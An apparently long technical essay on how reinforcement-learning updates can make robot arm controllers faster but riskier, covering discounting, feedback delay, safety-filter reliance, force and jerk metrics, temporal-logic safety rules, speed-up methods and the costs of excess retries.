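Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a number slightly below 1 for every step the robot takes to reach it. With a discount of 0.99, a success after $n$ steps is worth $0.99^n$ at the start of the rollout. Placing the mug in 60 steps is therefore worth 0.547, and placing it in 100 steps is worth 0.366. To cover the same path in 60 steps, the arm has to move 1.67 times as fast, with about 2.8 times the kinetic energy. The reward does not penalise that energy, or any extra force if the mug hits the shelf. For the slower approach to score higher, a penalty on the faster one would have to be worth more than 0.181 at the start of the rollout.

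Discounts in practice can be much steeper. Jiang and colleagues use 0.96 per step on arms that run at 10 steps a second, so each additional second cuts the value of a success by about a third, though only time spent in the difficult phase counts.

A reward can create time pressure even without a discount. If a robot earns one point for every step in which the goal holds, and the rollout always lasts 600 steps, it gets about 540 points for finishing at step 60 and 500 for finishing at step 100. A timeout also creates time pressure, but only for slow controllers, not for those that already finish early.

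Discounting can even favour speed at the expense of success. If the slow approach works 95% of the time, its expected value is $0.95 \times 0.366$, or about 0.35. The fast approach is worth more if it works at least 64% of the time. Engineers would probably reject an update like that because it would lower the success rate. The dangerous case is a faster approach that is just as reliable in the test conditions.

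Reinforcement learning can make a robot much faster. In *RL Token* (2026), the method that Jiang and colleagues used for their small networks, training halved the average number of steps on a cable-insertion task while matching the original policy's high success rate. But rollouts can also get shorter because the robot hesitates less, which doesn't make its hand move any faster near the shelf. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, and successful rollouts also became shorter. On one task, the median duration hardly changed, and the average fell because there were fewer long, hesitant attempts. A team can tell faster movement from reduced hesitation by plotting the hand's speed as well as the time to completion.

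### Tuning for nominal conditions

A controller can also become fragile when engineers tune it for speed in good conditions. Suppose $x$ is the distance between the hand and its target, and the controller moves the hand back at a speed proportional to that distance. If the measurement arrives $d$ seconds late, then

$$\dot x(t) = -K\,x(t-d)$$

where $K$ is the gain. This system is called an integrator with delay, and it is stable only if $Kd < \pi/2$, or about 1.57. At the limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so the hand swings back and forth without ever settling. Beyond the limit, the swings grow.

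With a delay of 0.05 seconds, both $K = 4$ and $K = 10$ are stable, since $Kd$ is 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The higher gain removes an error about three times as fast. If the engineers test only with this delay, they will choose $K = 10$, and the robot may well put more mugs on the shelf before the timeout.

If the camera network slows down and the delay rises to 0.2 seconds, the product of gain and delay is 0.8 for $K = 4$, which remains stable. For $K = 10$ it is 2.0, and the hand starts to swing about once every 0.75 seconds, with each swing almost twice as large as the one before. In a real arm, speed limits or a collision with the shelf would stop the growth. The higher gain can tolerate a delay of up to 0.157 seconds and the lower gain up to 0.393 seconds, but the success rate under nominal conditions does not show this difference.

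More sophisticated design methods can still produce a controller that is optimal for its nominal conditions but fails just outside them. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) examines controllers that minimise an average cost for a system with known dynamics and random noise. It shows that these controllers have no guaranteed tolerance for error in the assumed dynamics, although engineers had hoped they would. In one small example, an arbitrarily small error in one assumed gain can make the system unstable if the designer chooses large enough weights.

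Learned policies have no single $K$ that an engineer could check, but they can show similar trade-offs. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes changing a household robot from replanning at every step to carrying out 50 actions before looking again. Success on navigation tasks in an empty simulated house rose from roughly 30% to 100%. The longer sequences even prevented some collisions, because the robot no longer switched plans halfway through a doorway. But the robot also went about two seconds at a time without responding to anything new, and nobody tested what would happen if a person stepped in front of it.

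### Averages over many cases

Training minimises an average, so a common case has more influence than a rare one, even if the score includes safety. Suppose that camera images arrive late in 5% of the mug arm's rollouts. An update lowers the rate of unsafe rollouts from 12% to 10% when images are on time and raises it from 20% to 50% when they are late. The overall rate falls from 12.4% to 12.0%, so training would favour the update.

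Fan and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind when they drew their 607 pairs uniformly. One task, picking up a bowl from a small dish, supplied 222 of the pairs. Unsafe successes fell from 15 to 6 out of 20 on that task and from 29 to 24 across all ten tasks, but rose on two other tasks, from 1 to 5 and from 9 to 11. With 20 rollouts per task and a single training run, some of that could be chance. The main result of 90.8% came from three training runs that gave each task an equal chance of being drawn. None of these runs increased unsafe successes on the task that had gone from 9 to 11. The researchers also changed the length of training and the batches, so they could not attribute the difference to balancing alone.

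A more extreme version affects tasks missing from the training data. *SimpleVLA-RL* trained networks on nine LIBERO tasks and tested them on a tenth. Imitation learning raised success on the nine above 90%, but success on the tenth often dropped to zero. Reinforcement learning on the same nine tasks improved success on the tenth. The losses under imitation learning were in success, not safety, but they show that average success on the training tasks can rise while behaviour on other tasks collapses. The results also count against the view that reinforcement learning is always the riskier way to train.

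### Reliance on a safety filter

Some robots have a safety filter, software between the controller and the motors that blocks or alters dangerous commands. The filter can protect the robot during training while hiding the controller's tendency to issue those commands.

Suppose a filter limits the mug arm to 0.2 metres per second near the shelf. Whether the controller commands 0.2 or 0.5, the arm moves at 0.2 and the reward is the same. Training therefore does not push the commanded speed down, and the controller may come to rely on the filter for all braking. The success rate would still look excellent. If someone later installs the controller with a looser filter, or the filter loses track of the shelf, the arm will arrive at up to 0.5 metres per second, with up to about six times the kinetic energy.

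The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jiang and colleagues collected ten rollouts of a two-armed peg task in which a small network helped a large model, then trained the large model to copy them. Success fell from 100% with the helper to 60% without it. The large model soon reached situations that the recordings did not cover, and it had also picked up the helper's jitter. This evidence is indirect because the helper added skill rather than filtering out unsafe actions, and the drop was in success rather than safety. Even so, good results with a second component in the loop are weak evidence of how the controller behaves on its own.

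There is also evidence that training can prevent such dependence. When the large model acted alone during part of its training, and the helper only supplied suggestions afterwards, the model reached 100% without help. The small networks were trained while people could take over, and wherever a person did, training pulled the network towards that person's action. Engineers could do the same with a filter by training the controller to imitate the filtered command, or by penalising it each time the filter intervenes.

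The trace should include both the requested and the executed command. If the new version triggers the filter in 30% of rollouts and the old one in 5%, the engineers have found a change that they would not see in the arm's movements. In simulation, they can also rerun the matched cases with the filter off.

### When better skill reduces harm

A good objection is that an update that makes a robot more competent should prevent many accidents. Much of the damage that robots do comes from clumsiness: they miss the handle, drop the object or knock things over while trying to recover.

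*SafeManip* (2026) measures how often a robot breaks a rule when it enters a situation where the rule applies. For every policy tested, this rate was about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed rollouts as in successful ones. The measure already accounts for failed rollouts often lasting longer and so offering more chances for an accident. Across 18,000 simulated rollouts, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. Part of the gap must be due to difficult scenes that cause both failures and accidents, so turning a failure into a success may not reduce violations by the full difference.

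A model that engages with the task more often has more chances to break rules, which can outweigh this benefit. Peng and colleagues also trained π0 and SmolVLA, besides π0.5, on their safety-checked demonstrations. Both then broke rules less often in the rollouts where they engaged with the task, but their overall violation rates rose, from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA.

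A drop in failures can hide rougher successes. Suppose a controller succeeds in 80% of its rollouts and, using Fan and colleagues' percentages, breaks a rule in 22% of its successes and 58% of its failures. It then breaks a rule in $0.8 \times 22\% + 0.2 \times 58\% = 29.2\%$ of all rollouts. If an update raises success to 90% and the unsafe share of failures stays at 58%, the unsafe share of successes can rise from 22% to 26% before the overall rate gets worse. The engineers would see ten more successes per hundred rollouts and no increase in violations, even though the robot had become rougher when it succeeded.

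## More aggressive trajectories

A trajectory is more aggressive if it leaves less margin before harm, such as by applying a force closer to what would chip a mug or leaving less distance in which to stop. This definition is more useful than speed alone, which is how people tend to judge aggressiveness. An arm that swings an empty gripper through clear air at 1 metre per second is unlikely to harm anything, while an arm that presses a mug against a shelf at a few millimetres per second can break it.

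Engineers have to judge that margin from quantities in the trace, and each of the usual ones leaves something out.

### Speed and energy

Peak speed is the easiest quantity to log. Kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, also accounts for the moving mass, but neither measure depends on what the arm hits.

In a simple model of an impact, the arm and mug act like a mass $m$, and everything that gives way at the contact acts like a spring of stiffness $k$. If the spring absorbs all the energy, then $\tfrac12 mv^2 = \tfrac12 kx^2$, and the peak force $kx$ is

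$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

With a mass of 1 kg, a stiffness of 15,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 0.22 metres per second, the peak is 27 newtons, as in the constructed mug trace. A strip of felt on the shelf that cut the stiffness to a quarter would halve the force, although the arm would arrive with the same energy. (The model leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after the impact and raise the peak.)

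### Jerk and smoothness

Acceleration matters most for what the robot is carrying, since a sudden start can spill coffee from a mug. Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes, so it is useful for detecting jolts. Software usually computes both from differences between successive positions, which magnifies small errors. At 20 readings a second, an error of 1 mm in a single position can produce a false jerk of 24 m/s³.

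Fan and colleagues average positions over five steps to suppress noise, then check whether jerk exceeds 50 m/s³. The averaging must also flatten some real jolts. They keep speed, acceleration and jerk as diagnostics and leave them out of the safety score. Their recordings lack the distance to people, the load and the stopping distance needed to estimate risk from these measurements.

Smoothness scores summarise a whole movement. Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, a system for speeding up learned policies, use one called spectral arc length. A smooth reach speeds up once and slows down once, so its speed contains mostly low frequencies, while a jerky reach contains more high ones. The score is

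$$\text{SAL} = -\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\Big)^2}\,d\omega,\qquad \hat V(\omega)=\frac{V(\omega)}{V(0)}$$

where $V(\omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\omega$ in the speed profile and $\omega_c$ is a cut-off. A jerky movement has a more irregular spectrum, which makes the curve longer and the score more negative.

In the version they use, the cut-off moves with the spectrum, up to a cap. So as long as the cut-off stays below the cap, a robot that makes the same movement twice as fast gets the same score. This helps when comparing smoothness at different speeds, but it also means the arm can hit the shelf twice as hard without changing the score.

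Human judges can assess several aspects of a movement at once. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts watched videos of real robots and rated each attempt from 1 to 10 on success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. Their rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between each expert and the others. But videos do not show how hard a robot presses a mug against a shelf, and the researchers do not treat the collision criterion as a full safety check.

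### Force, torque and clearance

Contact force is more closely related to damage, but it omits the area of contact. Twenty newtons spread over the base of a mug is much gentler than the same force on its rim. A force sensor in the wrist measures contact at the gripper or the mug, but if the elbow hits a cupboard, software has to estimate the force from the joint torques. Such estimates usually give one combined force, so the forces from two objects pressing from opposite sides can partly cancel.

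Joint torque limits mainly protect the robot. Fan and colleagues use a limit of 87 newton metres, the rating of the four largest joints on their simulated tabletop arm, and none of the policies they tested exceeded it. A 27-newton push on a mug half a metre from a joint adds at most 13.5 newton metres to the torque on that joint, so this limit would not protect the mug.

Minimum clearance is the shortest distance between the robot and an obstacle. Time to collision is that distance divided by the closing speed. An arm 10 cm from the shelf and approaching at 0.3 metres per second would hit it in 0.33 seconds, while a closer arm, 3 cm away and approaching at 0.05 metres per second, would take longer, 0.6 seconds.

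How much time is enough depends on the speed. If the robot reacts after $t_r$ seconds and then slows at a rate $a$, it can stop before contact only if

$$\frac{d}{v} > t_r+\frac{v}{2a}$$

With the earlier reaction time of 50 milliseconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs a time to collision of at least 0.1 seconds at 0.2 metres per second, and 0.125 seconds at 0.3, to stop before contact. Both clearance and time to collision fall to zero whenever the robot is supposed to touch something, so a rule for the mug task has to exempt the moment the robot sets the mug down.

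### From a limit to a rule

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. In this language, "the force must always be at most 200 newtons" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\big(f(t)\le 200\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $T$ is the end of the rollout. A program can check the rule against a trace and also calculate its robustness margin:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\big(200-f(t)\big)$$

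The formula takes the minimum because exceeding the limit even once breaks an "always" rule. With a limit of 200 newtons, a rollout that peaks at 150 has a margin of 50, and one that peaks at 230 has a margin of −30. The constructed mug trace has a limit of 20 newtons and peaks at 27, so its margin is −7.

Rules can also have conditions. Fan and colleagues limit the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, but only while the object is touching the gripper and is more than 5 cm up. They drop the rule for putting a wine bottle in a rack, because that requires tilting the bottle by about 60 degrees.

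If a rollout has to satisfy several rules, its overall margin is the smallest of the separate margins. The sign still shows whether the rollout broke any rule, but the size means little because the separate margins may be in different units, such as 5 newtons and 3 degrees.

### How serious a violation is

To put violations on a common scale, Fan and colleagues choose a second value for each rule, a severe anchor $s$, beyond the limit $\tau$. The severity of a violation is

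$$d=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{|s-\tau|}\right)$$

For force, the limit is 200 newtons and the anchor is 400. With these values, the formula separates the two rollouts from the earlier example. The peak of 201 newtons gives $1/200$, or 0.005, and the peak of 500 newtons gives $300/200$, which the formula caps at 1.

Because of the cap, forces of 400 and 4,000 newtons also get the same score. Each rollout gets the severity of its worst violation, so a later collision raises the score only if it is worse than the earlier ones. If the arm touches itself, the rollout scores 1 however light the contact.

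The Violation Severity Index is the average severity over all rollouts, with safe ones counted as 0. One 500-newton collision in 100 rollouts gives an index of 0.01, and so does a peak of 202 newtons in every rollout. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the average over unsafe rollouts alone, which is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and a team comparing two versions of a controller needs both averages.

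### Where the limits come from

Contact-force limits usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work close to people. It sets limits for different regions of the body and allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained contact. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements.

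Fan and colleagues took their 200-newton limit from the standard's body-region values and used the factor of two for their severe anchor. But their simulated kitchens contain no people, and most of the contacts are with furniture and household objects. The standard's values concern pain and injury, so they can't be used to predict when a mug will chip. The simulator's forces are also approximate. The researchers therefore call their limits proxies and do not claim that a policy that meets them is safe on a real robot. Certifying a real installation would involve calibrated measurements with its actual arm, tool and load.

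The share of rollouts counted as safe depends heavily on the force limit. When Fan and colleagues halved the limit to 100 newtons, the average share of safe rollouts on LIBERO's tabletop tasks fell from 78.1% to 60.9%.

Justifying a limit can be harder than writing the rule. The same researchers tried adding a rule about twisting loads, such as those from a gripper wedged under a cupboard. The rule took about 35 lines of code and settings, and checking 600 stored rollouts took 1.3 seconds. Between 4% and 6.5% of the rollouts broke it, and most of those had passed the existing rules. The researchers left it out of the safety score because their only limit, 87 newton metres, came from the joint specification, which does not apply to contact with an object.

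For the mug, the engineers could press a few spare mugs against a shelf edge until they chipped, then set the limit well below the lowest force that chipped one.

### Short peaks

These constructed traces cover the last 0.4 seconds of a mug placement by each controller. The force stays constant during each 50-millisecond interval to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Force (N), by interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average | Peak |
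|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| New controller | 0 | 0 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 27 |

Both controllers apply the same average force and the same total impulse (force multiplied by time), 2 newton seconds. With a limit of 20 newtons, the old controller has a margin of 13 newtons, while the new one exceeds the limit by 7, a margin of −7. If the severe anchor is 40 newtons, the new controller's violation has a severity of 0.35.

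High percentiles can miss the peak as well. A 9.6-second rollout has about 192 intervals, so one bad interval is 0.5% of them and does not affect the 99th percentile. A rolling average over five intervals would reduce the 27-newton peak to about 6.4 newtons.

Real impacts can be much shorter than 50 milliseconds. In the spring model, contact lasts $\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, which is 26 milliseconds for the values above, and the force stays over 20 newtons for only 12 milliseconds. If the log takes one instantaneous reading every 50 milliseconds, it has about a 24% chance of recording the violation. With 200 readings a second, at least one is certain to be within 5% of the peak force. A contact four times as stiff lasts half as long, so it would need 400 readings a second for the same guarantee.

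The sensor and any filter in its electronics must also be fast enough. Each row of the log should include the highest force since the previous row and the time spent above the limit, because force violations are often very brief, while an object the robot has pushed aside usually stays there.

### Running policies faster than their demonstrations

Policies that learn from human demonstrations are often slow because steering a robot is awkward. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue et al., 2025) found that even operators with over 100 hours of practice could not move the robot's arms as fluently as their own hands. Several groups have tried to make such policies faster, and their results give some evidence about whether speed itself causes problems.

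The simplest way to speed up a robot arm is to send the same movement commands at shorter intervals. The arm then lags further behind its targets, so the network gets observations unlike those in its training data. Its successive plans may be inconsistent, and the motion becomes jerky.

SAIL makes several changes to prevent this. The network learns to predict where the arm went in the demonstrations, rather than where the operator told it to go, and a stiff, high-gain controller follows those positions closely. The system keeps each new plan consistent with the last unless the arm has drifted too far from its target. It also slows down for intricate movements and when the gripper opens or closes. The table gives the success rates in simulation, with the speed relative to the demonstrations in brackets.

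| Task | Original policy (about 1×) | Simple speed-up | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 95% (1.6×) | 100% (4.0×) |
| Move a can | 97% | 87% (2.5×) | 92% (3.2×) |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 83% | 55% (2.2×) | 86% (1.2×) |
| Stack cubes | 100% | 98% (2.3×) | 98% (3.5×) |
| Put a mug away | 68% | 56% (1.7×) | 72% (2.1×) |

SAIL nearly matched or beat the original policy on every task, but it ran only slightly faster on the most precise one, fitting the nut. On physical arms, it succeeded in 48 of 70 rollouts, against 34 for the simple speed-up, with no comparison at the original speed.

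None of the eight metrics that Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues define measures force, although the stiffer controller probably increases it. The researchers removed the simulated arm's torque limits to keep them from restricting its speed. In the can task, faster movement sometimes threw the can out of the workspace. On a real whiteboard-wiping task, where the arm has to keep pressing, SAIL did worse than the simple speed-up (7 successes out of 10 against 9), and the researchers suspect the stiff controller was the cause.

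DemoSpeedup changes the training data instead. It first trains a network on the original demonstrations and measures how much the network's proposed actions vary at each moment. Wide variation suggests that the exact movement does not matter much, so the method speeds up those parts more. Guo and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated tasks. With one type of network, average success rose from 70% to 74% while the robot ran about twice as fast. (The paper prints 77% and 82%, apparently from dividing the totals by 10 instead of 11.)

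In one study, researchers compared normal and accelerated training on a real two-armed robot, using six tasks and two types of network. The faster policy succeeded more often in 9 of the 12 comparisons. With accelerated training, one network put a pen in a cup in 24 of 30 trials instead of 16, and took 8.3 seconds instead of 19.5. The researchers think that fewer decisions per task gave errors less chance to build up. They had to increase the gripper's gain because some grippers could not keep up. It is unclear whether the robot gripped harder, because they measured only success and time.

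Their method also beat one that slowed the robot down only around contact. The robot sometimes needs to move carefully when it isn't touching anything, for instance when it withdraws its gripper from beside a plate it could knock over.

Later methods also vary the speed within a task. *VOLT* (2026) uses a vision-language model to choose which parts of a demonstration to accelerate, and gives an example in which speeding up everything made the robot spill water. *RePace* (2026) also speeds up demonstrations, and warns that shortening them may remove details of the movement that the policy needs to learn.

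Shirasaka, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPace*, come closest to treating speed as a question of margin. They leave the policy's path alone and find the shortest time $T$ in which the robot can follow it:

$$\min T\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\dot q_i|\le v_{\max,i},\quad |\ddot q_i|\le a_{\max,i},\quad v_{\text{hand}}\le v_{\text{contact}}\ \text{near contact}$$

Here $q_i$ is the position of joint $i$. The first two limits are those of the arm, and the third applies only where the software flags likely contact, which it does when a hand is within 8 cm of the other hand or 2 cm of the table, or when a network predicts from wrist-camera images that the hand will touch something within 20 steps (about 0.7 seconds at the original speed).

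On five commands for a real two-armed robot, this method succeeded in 64% of trials, compared with 44% when the robot moved slowly throughout. It took about half as long as the slow motion on four of the five commands. A version that obeyed only the joint limits largely failed, so a trajectory can be well within the motors' limits and still be too fast for the task. Operators stopped any trial that was heading for a collision and counted it as a failure, so this success rate is more informative about safety than most.

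### Whether faster motion can be safer

A faster robot may be just as safe as a slower one, or safer, and these experiments support that reasonable objection to treating speed as a warning sign. In the spring model, suppose one controller carries the mug 65 cm at a steady 0.2 metres per second, and another covers the first 60 cm at 0.5 and the last 5 cm at 0.05. The second controller's peak speed is 2.5 times higher, and it arrives after 2.2 seconds instead of 3.25, ignoring the fraction of a second it needs to slow down. If the mug catches the edge of the shelf, the peak force is 6 newtons with the second controller and 24 with the first, which exceeds the 20-newton limit.

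The evidence from real robots is weaker than this example because most of it is about how often robots succeed, and a policy can succeed more often while hitting things harder. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues saw sped-up arms knock into neighbouring cups and drop fruit, and nobody has shown that the successful rollouts were gentle.

An engineer can settle much of this for a particular update by plotting each version's gripper speed against its distance from the nearest obstacle. If the new mug controller were faster only when far from the shelf, its speed would be no reason to reject it. In the constructed trace, though, the gripper was still moving at 0.22 metres per second when the mug hit the edge.

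## Excess retries

In the constructed trace, the new mug controller hit the edge of the shelf, backed away and placed the mug on its second attempt. Without that retry, the rollout would have failed. Owners often want the robot to retry, but each retry gives the arm another chance to hit something. The success rate includes the benefit of retries but not this added risk.

An attempt is one continuous effort at a step of the task, such as grasping the mug or setting it on the shelf. It ends when the step succeeds or when the robot lets go, backs away or stops. A retry is another attempt at the same step in the same rollout. It is a useful recovery if its chance of success justified the added risk of harm, and an excess retry if it did not. Engineers have to judge this across groups of similar retries, because the outcome of any single retry depends partly on chance.

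### Counting attempts in a trace

Gripper closures are easy to count. *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents control several arms, treats a grasp as failed if the gripper closes to a width that does not match the object. But a count of closures leaves out any retry at the shelf, because the mug stays in the gripper throughout.

The mug log counts re-approaches instead. Its threshold is 5 cm, so an arm that backs off 4 cm and pushes again five times has made only one attempt. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains robot hands to grasp, counts an attempt from when a finger touches the object until all contact has been lost for 0.3 seconds. If a robot's software has separate skills, engineers can also count repeated calls to the same skill, although a learned skill may try several times within one call.

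Each of these rules gives a different count, so the engineers should choose one in advance and use it for both versions. They should also identify failures from the sensors or the simulator, as *RoboTeam* does, rather than from the controller's own reports. In *RoboTeam*, a step that fails once counts as failed even if the robot later completes it.

### How retries raise the success rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. All of $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

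$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical case, an old controller makes one attempt at placing a mug and succeeds 60% of the time. An update makes it slightly worse at placing mugs, so $p$ falls to 0.55, but also allows it three attempts. Its success rate rises by 31 percentage points to $1-0.45^3$, or 91%.

The new version makes a second attempt only if the first fails, and a third only if the first two fail. The expected number of attempts is therefore

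$$1+0.45+0.45^2 \approx 1.65$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of damaging contact, the risk per task rises from 2% to about 3.3%.

The additional successes account for most of that additional risk. If attempts are independent, the average number of attempts per success is $1/p$ whatever the retry limit, so it rises only from 1.67 to 1.82. A fairer test of the update would also give the old controller three attempts. The old controller would then succeed 94% of the time with 1.56 attempts per task, a higher success rate with fewer attempts than the new version.

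### Correlated failures

Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some cases are harder than others and most retries are on the hard ones. Suppose half the mugs are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average is still 55% on the first attempt, but the second attempt succeeds only 28% of the time and the third 21%. With up to three attempts, the robot succeeds on 74% of tasks and makes an average of 1.78 attempts per task, compared with 91% and 1.65 if attempts were independent.

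The robot may also repeat its mistake when it retries. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code for a robot that stacks cubes. The agent added a retry after failed grasps, which ran in about 20% of rollouts but did not improve success. It concluded that the retry missed in the same way because it used the same 1.5 cm correction as the first attempt. The next version varied the correction, but the code also used that number to aim the cube when placing it. This caused placement errors, and success was 76% instead of the roughly 85% the agent had expected. Using separate numbers for grasping and placing raised success to 83%.

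A failed attempt can also change the scene, for example by tipping the mug over or pushing it out of the camera's view. That can make the next attempt harder and more dangerous.

### What happens after a failed attempt

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu et al., 2026) tracked how individual retries ended. Its benchmark has 22 simulated tasks, from stacking cups to setting up a laboratory machine, with five starting states each. Four general-purpose AI models looked at the scene and chose the robot's movements directly: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. All four did the tasks with a 3D view of the scene, and Fable and Astra also did them with plain colour and depth images. Their instructions included the phrase "fumbling is not failing" and allowed unlimited retries within a step budget.

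The researchers divided each task into subtasks and sorted failed attempts into three types. In a precision miss, the robot had a workable plan but carried it out inexactly. In a wrong-approach failure, the planned grasp or push could not work. In a wrong-object failure, the model's interpretation of the scene was wrong. The table gives the results with the 3D view.

| Result of the next try | Sol | Opus | Fable | Astra |
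|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after a precision miss | 9% | 12% | 37% | 33% |
| Success after a wrong approach | 2% | 15% | 26% | 22% |
| Wrong approach after a wrong approach | 76% | 54% | 38% | 48% |
| Success after a wrong object | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues warn that the last row is noisy, since each model made only 5 to 14 retries after choosing a wrong object. Even 14 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%. The rows about wrong approaches cover far more retries, and they show that Sol usually failed again in the same general way.

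Retries raised the share of all subtasks Astra completed from 34% within one try to 43% within two and 50% after five or more. No model attempted more than 82% of the subtasks, so Astra's first tries succeeded on at least 41% of those it attempted. Its retries succeeded less often, about 27% of the time when averaged over the three types of failure. For Sol, the same calculation gives about 5%, or roughly 19 retries for each success.

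A controller also has to recognise a failure before it can retry. The models wrongly treated 24% to 39% of attempted subtasks as complete. Treating a completed subtask as a failure would instead cause needless retries, such as picking up a mug that is already on the shelf. Sharma and colleagues report how often retries worked, but not the contact forces needed to judge how much harm the retries risked.

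### Deciding when to abandon an attempt

In an earlier experiment, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024, *To Err is Robotic*) tested whether better timing makes retries more useful. They took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and added a value function, a second network that estimates from camera images how close the robot is to finishing. The software compares the robot's progress over the last second or so with what an expert would have achieved. If the robot is behind even after allowing for uncertainty in the estimate, it withdraws its arm and tries again. For the retry, the software samples several possible movements and picks the one that stays furthest from where earlier attempts failed.

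The researchers compared this with withdrawing the arm at fixed intervals based on how long an expert takes. The table gives the average number of steps taken to lift simulated objects, counting a failed rollout as the full 400 steps.

| Objects | Original policy | Fixed intervals | Value-guided | Value-guided, avoiding earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 171 | 184 | 160 | 136 |
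| New | 198 | 202 | 172 | 172 |
| Chosen to be difficult | 246 | 232 | 192 | 177 |
| Average | 205 | 206 | 174 | 162 |

On average, retrying at fixed intervals saved no time. Du and colleagues think the retries interrupted the robot too often, including when the attempt was going well. The 400-step limit excluded the time spent withdrawing the arm. If the averages also exclude that time, the saving over the original policy is smaller than it looks.

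Abandoning an attempt can also be gentler than continuing it. On a real cabinet door, the original policy often pushed the handle too close to its pivot, where turning it takes excessive force, and got stuck. When the value-guided version made no progress, it pulled back and often pushed somewhere with better leverage. In simulation, it sometimes withdrew from a bad grasp before trying to lift, which reduced the risk of knocking the object off the table. In cases like these, more retries could accompany lower forces.

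### Learned recovery

Newer systems learn to recover during training. *FoRe* (2026) trains a separate retry policy with reinforcement learning, starting from simulated scenes that resemble the aftermath of a failed grasp. The reward depends only on whether the object passes a lift test, not on how hard the gripper squeezes.

In *Dr. Grasp-RL*, 14.1% of one policy's successes on new objects came after the first attempt, as did 19.4% of the successes of a second policy that learned from it. The share was at most 0.8% for the competing methods. This is good evidence that the hand can regrasp an object, but the share of late successes would also rise if first attempts got worse. *Dr. Grasp-RL* therefore advises reading these shares alongside the overall success rate.

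Retry limits also affect published scores. *Fabrica* (2025), a system for assembling objects with two real robot arms, completed more steps without help as the researchers raised the limit from one trial per step to two and then three. *FAR* (2026), another retry method, counts a real rollout as successful if the robot finishes within three attempts. A team that compares such a score with a single-attempt success rate could mistake the effect of a higher retry limit for greater skill.

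Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results on real robots, with π*0.6, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They trained it on its own rollouts, some with corrections from a human operator. This practice more than doubled throughput (successful tasks per hour) on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On folding T-shirts and shorts, where success was already high, two rounds of practice raised throughput by 50%.

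Higher throughput could come from fewer retries, faster retries or less hesitation, and Amin and colleagues do not report retry counts in their main results. Their reward is $-1$ for every step and a large penalty $C$ for failure, which discourages wasted time. Suppose a robot can either stop and fail, or make another attempt that takes $n$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$. The attempt scores better on average if

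$$pC > n$$

Suppose the penalty for failure is worth 10,000 steps and an attempt takes 500. Another attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5%. This calculation ignores collisions unless they cause the whole rollout to fail. In the espresso task, dropping the coffee holder or spilling the coffee does count as a failure, even if the robot then makes a good cup.

### Measures that separate recovery from excess

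This table splits the 200 matched cases from the constructed mug example by attempt. The totals match the earlier success rates of 80% and 89%.

| Attempt | Old: tries | Old: successes | New: tries | New: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 144 (72%) | 200 | 132 (66%) |
| Second | 28 | 14 (50%) | 64 | 32 (50%) |
| Third | 4 | 2 (50%) | 30 | 10 (33%) |
| Fourth | 0 | – | 20 | 4 (20%) |
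| **Total** | 232 | 160 | 314 | 178 |

First-attempt success fell from 72% to 66%, so the new controller's higher score comes entirely from retries. Attempts per success rose from 1.45 to 1.76, and attempts per task rose from 1.16 to 1.57. The percentages for later attempts count only cases in which the earlier attempts failed. For the new controller, these percentages fall steadily, and the last 20 attempts produced four successes.

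Attempts per task is a rough measure of exposure because attempts differ in risk. A controller that backs away before touching the shelf may make more attempts but have less contact with it. For each task, the engineers should therefore also record contact time, peak force and the number of close approaches to the shelf.

It also helps to measure how much the robot changes its movement between attempts, such as the distance between successive grasp points or the angle between successive approaches. In one example from *GraRe* (2026), a method for choosing among possible grasps, a robot clearing objects failed twice to lift a mug from nearly the same direction, then succeeded after changing direction by about 22 degrees. Across the full sequences, 21 of the 25 attempts that followed a failure succeeded, though some may have been at a different object. A few such examples cannot show that the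 change of angle caused the success, but a controller that repeats almost the same movement after a failure is likely to fail again. A shadow run, where the new version proposes actions while the old one keeps control, tends to miss such repetition because the new version never has to respond to its own failures.

### When one more try is worth it

Another attempt is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

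$$p_n V > q_n H + c$$

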